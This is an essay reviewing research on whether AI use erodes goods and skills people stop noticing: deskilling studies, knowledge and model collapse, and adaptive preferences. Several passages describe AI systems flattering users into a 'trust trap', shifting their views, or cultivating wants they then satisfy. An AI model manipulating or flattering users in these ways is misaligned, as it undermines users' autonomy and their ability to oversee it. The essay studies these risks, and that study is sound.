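Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They propose standards suited to each system's role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A written standard can outlast the preferences of those who wrote it. The ban on towed fishing gear on the Dogger Bank, for instance, came from legal duties rather than a survey of what people wanted. But someone would still have to include the good in the standard before everyone stopped valuing it.

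### When people and AI systems change each other

Two models from 2026 follow this process over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The values that suit society, E, drift slowly. A person's values, V, move towards E at rate w, but also towards the assistant's picture of them, M, at rate α. The assistant updates that picture at rate λ:

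dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Because the picture is always a little out of date, the assistant holds the person back. If E moves at a steady speed v, the person's values eventually trail behind it by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λw)

With the researchers' default settings (α and λ of 0.1, w of 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues regard the extra lag as a drawback. They also warn of a "trust trap" in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, while both lag behind changes in the world. Flattery from the assistant makes the trap harder to notice.

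For an omitted good, the same lag could be an advantage. When a good disappears, the values that suit the new conditions are those of people who do not miss it. An assistant that kept reminding its user of older values would slow the user's adjustment to the loss and give people longer to object. Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence whenever a person's values fall behind, which would speed up adaptation to both useful changes and losses. They do not claim that adapting is always right, and they accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

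*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a different loop. An AI system produces several items, people pick the one they like best, and the next version of the system learns from their picks. Meanwhile, people's tastes drift towards whatever the system tends to produce. If the system learns only from these picks, an item with a large enough head start eventually crowds out all the others, and people come to prefer it. If another item had had that head start, it would have won instead, and people would have been just as content.

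*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for beliefs. AI systems learn from people, influence them, and then learn from them again, which may lead a population to settle on a false belief. This is closer to a shifted baseline than the model by Wei and colleagues, because it concerns what people believe rather than what they like.

Wei and colleagues also found a way to prevent the collapse. If designers mix a large enough share of fixed outside data into every round of training, the system and people's tastes always settle in the same place, wherever they began. The outside data serves as a record that stays the same when people's tastes change. Designers can also choose that data to preserve a given amount of variety.

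Such a record, like the water company's readings at the invented lake, helps only if it covers the good in question and dates from before the loss. If designers collected the data after C had fallen to 2.5, it would also hold the system steady, but at that lower level.

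## Evidence from AI systems now in use

The formal models suggest that people could lose a good as they use AI and never ask for it back, because they don't notice the decline and newcomers take the lower level as normal. Researchers have measured some declines of this kind but know much less about whether people notice them. None of the studies here follows successive groups of newcomers.

Research on how AI affects people's thinking is still limited. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers on possible harm to attention, memory and reasoning. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied mostly on self-reports. Nearly all the AI studies examined adults or university students, so they provide little evidence about people who grow up with AI. The review looked only for harm, so it does not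 show whether AI does more harm than good.

### Doctors working without their AI

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, mainly for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Their objective is to flag growths and does not include doctors' ability to find them alone.

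*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 examinations done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

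*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three beginners who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each doctor did after training. The table shows how often the doctors found something when working without AI.

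| Study | Doctors | What they had to find | No AI use yet | After AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained, in two groups | An adenoma | 30.3% | 35.5% |

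In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer people per 1,000 patients than before. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies at the same centres rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The researchers did not adjust for workload, and tired or hurried doctors could miss more growths whether or not they had come to depend on AI. The study also compared autumn with winter and had no group of doctors who never received the tool. For such reasons, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the study as an early signal. The review found no other direct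 evidence of lost skill in medicine.

The Norwegian trial found no significant loss in either group. In the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as Poland's adjusted figure of 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

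Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. The Polish doctors may therefore have kept the skill but paid less attention on days without AI. If so, their results should recover once they give up AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall after AI arrived, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

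When working without AI, the beginners who had trained with it did better than those who had trained conventionally. They also spent about a minute longer on inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. But a comparison of six doctors is weak evidence about training in general. Orzeszko and colleagues examined 6,000 patients, so the percentages are precise, but one gifted trainee could account for much of the gap. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

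AI may help patients even if doctors' unaided skill declines. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The loss of skill matters when the tool fails, when a clinic cannot afford it, or when someone has to judge whether its advice is right.

### Programmers and accountants

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with access to web search and instructions. The researchers prompted a random half to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

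Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the assistant caused the difference. But the engineers did one task and took one quiz, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would last or grow. It also measured skills that the engineers failed to gain, while the Polish study concerned skills that its participants already had. If newcomers don't learn a skill, a profession could lose it even if no experienced member gets worse at it.

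A 2018 study of accountants covers a longer period, though their software did not use AI. They had relied on an automated system for more than ten years, and when they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study, expects that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience, but he has not yet tested this forecast by comparing generations of programmers.

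### Which ideas disappear from the answers

AI may also reduce the range of ideas people come across. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured which climate solutions language models mention. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to act as helpful assistants. The study covered models from eight open families, several commercial models and one model specialised in climate questions.

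The researchers wrote 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising response to climate change and asked every model each version 50 times. They sorted the solutions in the 92,800 answers into 48 topics. The further training made answers less varied, and larger models' answers varied even less. Renewable energy became much more common in the answers, while social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became rarer.

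Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear in the larger assistants' answers. Their figure is an odds ratio, which can sound more dramatic than the change in probability. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83%, or about eight times as often.

The pattern varied between models. The commercial models mentioned nuclear energy far more often than the open assistants, but rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. The specialised climate model kept more of the base models' variety. Asking the commercial models to brainstorm before answering brought back some missing topics but reduced mentions of clean transport. Answers were also less varied in a second test, on poverty and homelessness. Universal basic income and retraining came up more often, and landlord and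 pension reform less often.

Some narrowing is to be expected, because the questions asked for a single sentence about the best solution. A model that always names a good answer will show less variety than one that sometimes names a poor one. The study compared two versions of each model, not the same model's answers over several years, and it did not measure what users came to believe. A user who gets an answer about solar panels can still ask about nuclear power if they have heard of it.

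The choice of baseline also affects what this study can detect. A base model learns from only some of what people have written, and Peter and colleagues say that it already compresses that material. An idea missing from the base model would not count as a loss, even if it was common in books that the developers never used. Peter and colleagues also cite a separate study of 27 models, which found a narrower range of claims in the models' answers than in simple web searches.

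### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to examine how good advice could reduce what everyone knows. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to general knowledge. The doctor benefits from treating the patient better, but most of the benefit from the general knowledge goes to other people.

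An AI system that gives accurate advice about a patient reduces the doctor's reason to study. The doctor may make a better decision today, but adds less to the general medical knowledge that later doctors can use. That knowledge needs constant renewal because new diseases and treatments make it out of date. Once it declines, studying a particular case becomes less useful, so the next group of doctors studies even less.

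In the model, general knowledge X changes from one period to the next according to

next X = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + λIe)]

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much their effort adds. Σ² measures how fast the world changes. More effort or wider pooling raises X, and faster change lowers it.

Knowledge can disappear completely only if effort falls sharply. The cost of effort is e^α/α, and a lower α makes people's effort more responsive to its benefits. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a society close to having no general knowledge can lose what remains if α − 1 is less than 1/4. When very little knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. Whether the loss continues depends on whether people's actual effort falls by more than that, which the table shows for several values of α.

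| α | Effort left when knowledge halves | Effort needed to keep it there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% | 25% | Knowledge keeps falling |
| 1.25 | 25% | 25% | Borderline |
| 1.5 | 50% | 25% | Knowledge recovers |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | Knowledge recovers |

When α is below 1.25, society can have two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI raises the amount of general knowledge a society needs to avoid the second outcome, and beyond a certain accuracy every society ends up with none. When α is above 1.25, AI can still reduce general knowledge but cannot eliminate it. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with compulsory training as an example where this milder outcome is more likely.

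In the basic model, the AI system's advice becomes useless even though it does not get worse, because people no longer know enough to apply it. The model assumes that knowledge of a particular case has no value without general knowledge, which is reasonable for a doctor choosing a treatment but less so for a driver following directions in an unfamiliar city.

Each generation in the model inherits the whole public record, sees how much of it is still useful, and sensibly decides how much to study. Nobody forgets anything or misjudges the past. A collapse therefore doesn't require a shifted baseline, though a shifted baseline could keep people from noticing one. The loss occurs because people stop producing the good, whereas in the 2021 theorems the system takes resources away from an omitted good.

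### Evidence for the model and objections to it

Some public sources of knowledge have become less active since chatbots arrived. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about 25% relative to comparable sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar work on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

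The comparison with other sites makes ChatGPT a likely cause of the fall. But a question that no longer appears on Stack Overflow may have moved to a private chat or a company's internal pages. Kallel and El Louadi say that the figures cannot show whether knowledge has moved or is no longer produced. A programmer outside the company cannot read the answer in either case, so the effect on her may be much the same.

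Kallel and El Louadi's critique, published in July 2026, makes five objections to the model:

- It treats the kinds of knowledge as fixed, so it cannot count new skills that people develop by working with AI.
- It assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, although AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has done so.
- It depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured.
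- People have made similar predictions before, as when Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory.
- Its proposed limit on AI accuracy is politically unrealistic, because no company wants to make its product worse.

The most serious objection is the missing measurement, because whether the model predicts a collapse or a milder decline depends on it. Doctors and lawyers may keep studying even when AI gives good answers, because they have licences and reputations to protect, but people looking for a quick fix to a spreadsheet may not. The fall on Stack Overflow can't fill this gap, because it is a fall in public questions, not total effort. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and tracking how much each team contributes in public.

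The objection about new knowledge is only partly fair. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI itself produces some general knowledge. In that version, shared knowledge can still decline sharply, but some remains even if people make no effort. How much remains depends on how well AI can replace human discovery, so the objection becomes stronger as AI does more original research.

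Socrates' example is a reason for caution about predictions of decline, but it does not settle the present case. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that writing stored people's reasoning, while AI can do some of it for them. They accept that the problem described in the model is real, and think the best remedy is to improve the ways people pool and check knowledge, which always helps in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues' other remedy is to halt such AI systems temporarily while knowledge recovers, then permanently limit their accuracy.

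In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model makes one decision and then leaves, so older people never live alongside younger ones and teach them, and argues that adding grandmothers would change the conclusion about collapse. As with shifting baselines, such teaching could help only while older people still remembered and younger people still wanted to learn.

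### Models that learn from other models

The decline of public writing also affects AI developers, who use it to train new models. If they use text generated by earlier models instead, the new models may undergo model collapse, in which each generation loses some of what the last one learned, usually starting with rare things. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model learns from that text and writes another of the same length. Even if the model reproduces the word's frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the word will not appear in the new text, in which case the next model cannot learn it.

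Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first model was trained on part of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one was trained on a new text of the same size. The table shows the number of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) in the training text after 12 generations, as a share of the number at the start.

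| What each new model learned from | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text, the rest model output | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All past text, including the original | 100% |
| Only the model output that seemed most likely when judged against other human text | 2% |

Selecting the most plausible output made the loss much worse, because unusual words make a sentence look less likely. A developer who filters text for quality could therefore remove rare knowledge by accident. In a separate test, a more advanced model kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% that chance losses alone would have left. Le started each generation from the same pretrained version, which probably preserved words that the copying would otherwise have erased.

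Le describes the share of knowledge that a line of models keeps, q, as

next q = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

where φ is the chance that fresh data supply a piece of knowledge, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the world changes and makes it false. If φ is 0.1, σ is 0.9 and nothing changes, the models eventually keep 53% of the knowledge. If a tenth of it goes out of date in each generation, they keep 37%. Without fresh data they eventually keep none, just as attachment to a vanished good runs out when parents can pass on only part of it.

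People have to supply the fresh data, and they have less reason to do so when they can ask a model. Le connects this to Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody copied. Some people must keep doing the work of learning what is true now. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the economics of effort.

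### Whether several models forget less than one

Different models may lose different things and so correct one another. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. In each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it among the models again as training text. They then tested how well the models predicted passages from real Wikipedia articles.

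A single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best on average. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Larger models deteriorated faster when there were only one or two of them, so the advantage of having several grew with model size. It also remained when a tenth of the training text was fresh.

The models in the experiment had about 125 million to 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, while Hodel and West put current leading models at around a trillion or more. The experiment's models also differed from one another only because the researchers had split the training text at random. Commercial models share much of their training text, so using models from several companies may add less variety than the experiment suggests. The test measured how well the models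 predicted ordinary text, which a group of models could do well while still losing unusual ideas.

A theoretical result gives some reason to expect specialised AI models to help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. Systems that learn from a particular community or topic improve learning in every setting the paper covers. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

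### How this resembles human forgetting

Model collapse resembles the loss of knowledge between human generations because each learner starts from what the last one passed on. Once every copy of something is gone, nobody can recover it from within the group. Outside information, such as fresh text for a model or an old catch record for a fisher, can stop the decline.

People tend to forget what is rare, but what they remember also depends on what others talk about and teach, as with the baiji on the Yangtze and the Aboriginal stories of the rising sea. The models in Le's basic test had no such help and retained words mainly according to how often the words appeared.

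Developers can also undo a model's forgetting by starting again from the original text or an earlier model if they have saved it, as Le did, but nobody can restore an old fisher's memory after his death. A model can lose a word without changing anyone's idea of what is normal, so model collapse is evidence about lost knowledge, not about shifted baselines. It could contribute to a shift if people came to rely on the models to learn what used to exist.

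### Whether people notice and newcomers adapt

Many people know that AI could weaken their skills. In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This suggests that people see the risk, but they can worry about losing skills in the future without noticing that their skills have already declined. The Polish researchers worked from examination records, which do not show whether the 19 doctors knew they were finding fewer adenomas.

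The accountants' case suggests how a decline in skill could stay hidden. While the software worked, they had little chance to notice what they had forgotten. A reliable AI tool could have the same effect, much as a live screen might keep office workers from missing a window. The decline at the Polish centres was noticed because the tool was off on some days and the doctors recorded what they found.

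Orzeszko and colleagues' study comes closest to comparing people trained before and after AI arrived, and it suggests improvement rather than decline. But it compared the performance of two small groups of doctors at the same career stage, and did not measure what they considered a normal detection rate. Doctors who train with AI might come to expect more from an examination, which would raise their baseline.

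*The Generational Long View of AI* uses the term "silent cognitive erosion" for a gradual, long-term weakening of judgment and oversight that people may miss because AI seems to be working well. It also describes how education and institutions could counteract this. The underlying article calls its framework heuristic and non-predictive. It reports no data on different generations, so it offers a hypothesis to test but no evidence that the erosion is happening.

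Colonoscopy would suit such a test, because clinics already record how often doctors find adenomas. Every five years, researchers could ask new and experienced doctors how often a competent doctor working without AI found adenomas in 2020, and compare their answers with the records. If unaided detection had fallen and only the experienced doctors knew the earlier rate, this would be generational amnesia. A similar study of public debate would need a record of how many different climate solutions people could name before they used chatbots.

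## How far findings about nature carry over to goods left out of an AI objective

Most of the evidence about shifted baselines comes from fish, birds, forests and weather. Applying it to a good that an AI objective omits takes an argument with five steps:

1. The omitted good declines.
2. The decline is gradual, or something masks it.
3. People set their norms by what they have experienced.
4. Records do not correct those norms.
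5. Later people therefore do not ask for the good.

The argument holds only if every step does. If each step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance. Researchers usually chose places where the environment was deteriorating, so the studies of nature are mostly evidence about how people set norms and whether records correct those norms.

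Four goods can serve as test cases. Solitude is time spent without the company of people or software. Craft is making things well by hand. Self-reliance is being able to manage without help. Unmediated friendship is friendship in which no AI system drafts the messages or takes a friend's place. People value these goods partly for their results, but each is also plausibly worth having for its own sake.

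### Whether the goods would decline unnoticed

The formal model predicts a decline only for goods that compete with the AI objective for some resource. Solitude competes with an AI companion whose objective is hours of conversation, because the user cannot spend those hours alone. Self-reliance is also at risk, since an assistant that completes as many tasks as possible leaves its user fewer to practise on. Craft is safer, because a factory can sell cheap bowls without stopping anyone from making their own, and people may have more time for craft if machines do more of the paid work. Friendship could decline or benefit, because an assistant might fill evenings that people used to spend with friends, or it might help friends find a date when they are all free.

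Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, compares AI development to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, as James Scott described it in *Seeing Like a State*. Foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth, and with it the fruit, mushrooms, birds and game. Timber output rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century. The soil also grew poorer and the trees more vulnerable to disease and storms, but this became visible only after several generations.

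Here the pursuit of a narrow objective destroyed the goods it left out, without any AI. But the foresters eventually found out, because the trees needed the soil that the undergrowth had enriched. When an objective depends on a good it omits, losing that good will eventually worsen the measured results, and whoever runs the system will want to know why. A company that sells AI companionship would get no such warning if its customers lost the ability to be alone, and its sales might even rise.

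AI has spread quickly, so if people lose goods gradually, it must be because the goods themselves fade slowly. People don't lose a craft or a friend on the day they install an AI assistant. They may skip one phone call and then another, and a good substitute can hide the loss, as Kahn feared screens would for people without windows.

### Whether people's norms would follow

People seem to take their values, as well as their beliefs, from the conditions they grew up in. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys across many countries in which values differ between generations. They also cite Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values change as newer generations replace older ones. This evidence is more relevant to human goods than any study of fish, though it concerns what people want, not what they believe about the past.

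Norms about friendship may already differ by age. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that older adults come to AI with a firmer distinction between persons and machines, while younger people have grown up with talking software. If so, younger users should be more willing to believe that an AI system has a mind, and older users who change their view should find the change more unsettling. Friendship with software could then seem normal to young people from the start.

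People can still come across the four goods by chance, whereas a young fisher on the Yangtze could not come across a paddlefish that way. Anyone can end up alone on a walk with a flat phone battery, or make a friend at a bus stop. People are therefore unlikely to forget what solitude and friendship are, but the amount they consider normal can shift, such as how often they see their friends or how long they can bear to be alone.

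Some wants also do not depend on a baseline. A lonely person wants company even if nobody has told him that people used to have more of it, but few people feel a similar lack because they have never made a chair. Later generations should therefore keep asking for friendship longer than for craft, unless a substitute relieves the loneliness. Kanwal and Tran add that broad values, such as benevolence and security, are fairly persistent across societies, while more particular preferences vary. People might keep saying that friendship matters more than anything even as their idea of friendship comes to include less.

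### What records could correct

Fishery managers have catch records because people sold the fish. No comparable records exist for solitude or friendship, and it would be hard to start keeping them. Schmer-Galunder borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink and a twitch, which are the same movement of the eyelid. Only someone who knows the intention and the social setting can tell them apart. Similarly, a phone company could count the messages between two friends without knowing whether either friend wrote any of them.

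Descriptions survive much better than counts. A reader can learn far more about having a friend from novels, letters and diaries than about cod from a logbook, and films show potters' hands at work. An AI system can search this material in seconds, which is a good reason to expect less forgetting than in nature.

But someone has to think to ask, and the material has to be available. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, warns that AI systems trained on large quantitative datasets may undervalue local practices that are hard to digitise. One expert feared that knowledge of wild plants would erode as people came to rely on AI tools that leave it out. A reader can also learn from a description that a skill existed without learning how to do it.

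### When the system shapes the feedback

Unlike a shrinking fish stock, an AI system can persuade the people whose reactions it learns from to want something else. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. When this happens, people's choices are weak evidence of how well off they are.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system that maximised Bob's satisfaction would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. An assistant could gradually weaken someone's wish to manage alone in the same way.

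Some evidence suggests that AI systems can change people's minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite a study in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Neither study measured attachment to a good like solitude, and the second suggests that AI could also correct people's mistaken beliefs about the past.

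Self-reliance has a further weakness because, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to supervise it. A fisher who never saw a grouper can still tell when his net is empty, but someone who has never drafted a contract may not notice that the assistant's version leaves out a clause.

### Witnesses and holdouts

After a fast change, many people still remember what came before. Someone who was 20 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and lives to 85 will be able to describe life before it until 2087. By contrast, few people could compare the start and end of the bluefin tuna's decline in the Kattegat from memory. Witnesses help only if they remember correctly and younger people listen, but people will be able to consult those who remember life before ChatGPT for decades.

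Some communities may also opt out, such as a monastery that keeps hours of silence or a workshop that trains apprentices by hand. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models whether people who work without AI can bring others back to unaided work. In the model, the value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and work with AI has a fixed value, b. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. People occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen person and are more likely to copy someone who is doing better.

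In the simplest version, a population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, that is, if AI does better than an expert. Reversing this is harder, because once everyone relies on AI, anyone who gives it up starts with almost no skill and may switch back before relearning enough to impress others. With Lambiotte's usual settings, unaided work can spread again only if b falls below about 0.32, or 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. Between that lower threshold and 1, both expert work and reliance on AI are stable, so a long enough period of cheap AI can leave people dependent on it even after the price has gone back up.

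Changes in AI use also depend on who has the skill, because AI use falls when the average skill of non-users is above b. Suppose b is 0.6, half the population uses AI, and average skill is 0.5. AI use starts to fall if non-users average 0.8 and users 0.2, but starts to rise if both groups average 0.5. A craft that a few people practise well may therefore be safer than one that everyone only partly remembers.

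In the model, unaided work has value only for its quality, so the model leaves out potters who would keep making pots by hand even if a machine made better ones. It also assumes that anyone can copy anyone else, whereas some communities keep to themselves. Such a community can preserve a practice more easily, but outsiders then seldom see what they are missing.

### Whether later people would have lost anything

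The five steps rest on the assumption that a good remains good when nobody wants it, and a critic may reject this. Suppose that in 2150 hardly anyone cares for solitude. People have read the old books about it, some have tried it for a month, and they prefer company. The critic would say that their values have changed, as ours have about duelling, and that they have forgotten nothing of worth. On this view, we could call the change a loss only by assuming that their great-grandparents were right.

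Some historical cases support the critic. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), printing spread general knowledge instead of eroding it, and calculators raised what people demand of mathematicians. Those who worried that people would do less mental arithmetic were probably right, but wrong about how much this would matter.

The critic can also question the judgment of earlier generations, who may have praised self-reliance because help was hard to get. If people come to like whatever they cannot avoid, there is as much reason to doubt the first generation's love of the good as the last generation's indifference to it.

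One reply is that calculators are a poor guide to some of these goods. People mostly did sums to get the answer, which a calculator supplies. But people usually value a friend as well as the friend's comfort and advice, so a machine that gave better comfort and advice could not replace friendship in the same way. Self-reliance is a harder case, because many people want it mainly in case help fails.

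This reply still depends on what people value now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several ways preferences change. When someone learns something or thinks harder, her later preference is better informed. Preferences can also drift, adapt to what is available, or change by choice, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it. In these cases, the new preference is no more informed or rational than the old one. So a generation isn't right just because it came later or earlier. The critic's case is strong if later people know what they have given up, but much weaker if they don't.

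### Adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem under the name "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster, a social theorist, took his example from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) explains that the fox stops wanting the grapes because he believes he cannot have them, but does not know that this is the reason. Elster objects to this unconscious process because it undermines the fox's autonomy. He contrasts it with character planning, in which a person knows her limits and deliberately cultivates wants that she can satisfy. An injured footballer does this if she trains herself to enjoy coaching.

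Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. It is often sensible to stop wanting what one cannot have, but the fox in Aesop's fable also denies that the grapes he cannot reach were worth having.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness if she has learned to have "realistic" desires (quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). A government that measured well-being by satisfaction alone would see little reason to help her.

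Martha Nussbaum, also a philosopher, compares what people want with a list of central capabilities, the things that everyone should be able to do or be. She considers a preference adaptive if injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has led someone not to want an item on the list. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she accepts that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. To limit paternalism, she asks only that people be able to have these things, whether or not they choose them. For solitude, this would mean keeping quiet rooms available without requiring anyone to use them.

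Elster and Nussbaum differ on whether someone born after a loss can have an adaptive preference. For Elster, people form one by belittling an option they know about but can't reach, as the fox does with the grapes. A woman who has never heard of solitude can't belittle it, so she doesn't have an adaptive preference in his sense. His account fits people who live through a loss and talk themselves out of minding it. Nussbaum's account also covers people born later, because it includes ignorance, but it requires somebody to decide what belongs on the list of goods, whatever people say they want.

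LibreTexts also gives a narrower definition by the philosopher Serene Khader. A preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would not have formed in good ones. Friendship is probably part of basic flourishing, but craft may not be. A generation's indifference to craft might therefore not count as an adaptive preference by this definition, even if that generation had lost something valuable.

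### Telling adaptation from reasonable change

It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt, who studied British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past disadvantage strongly influenced whether they did. But Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the idea in research on poorer countries. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) discusses the problem using the example of young people who had rejected higher education, a choice an academic could easily mistake for a lack of ambition.

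Khader warns of three such mistakes. Suppose a young man says he would rather spend his evenings with an AI companion than with friends. An observer may blame his psychology when the obstacle is that he works nights. If he is giving up company for a year to pass an exam, she may overlook the trade-off. If he and his friends talk to the companion together, she may fail to recognise a form of friendship unlike her own. A review of Khader's book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, stresses that outsiders should treat oppressed people as agents making reasonable choices from the options they have.

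Colburn tests a preference by asking whether it could survive knowledge of its cause. He imagines a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience members want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find other reasons for wanting it or disown the desire. Someone could likewise tell the young man that the company trained his companion to keep him talking, and see whether he still preferred it.

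This test works less well for someone who has never known the alternative, because it is possible that nobody hid anything from her. People can also invent reasons for their preferences afterwards. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient, and so disapproves of her own wish not to wash the dishes. If she reflects on her preferences, she may side with the wish to be obedient.

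Another test is whether people who know both conditions prefer the lost one. Older people alone cannot settle this, because they all experienced the two conditions in the same order and may prefer the one they knew when they were young. Researchers could recruit teenagers who have grown up with AI companions and have a random half spend a year without them, with plenty of chances to meet other people. If that half later chose to spend much more time with friends than the other half did, this would suggest that the teenagers had wanted less of it because they didn't know what it was like. If the two groups chose alike, the critic's case would be stronger.

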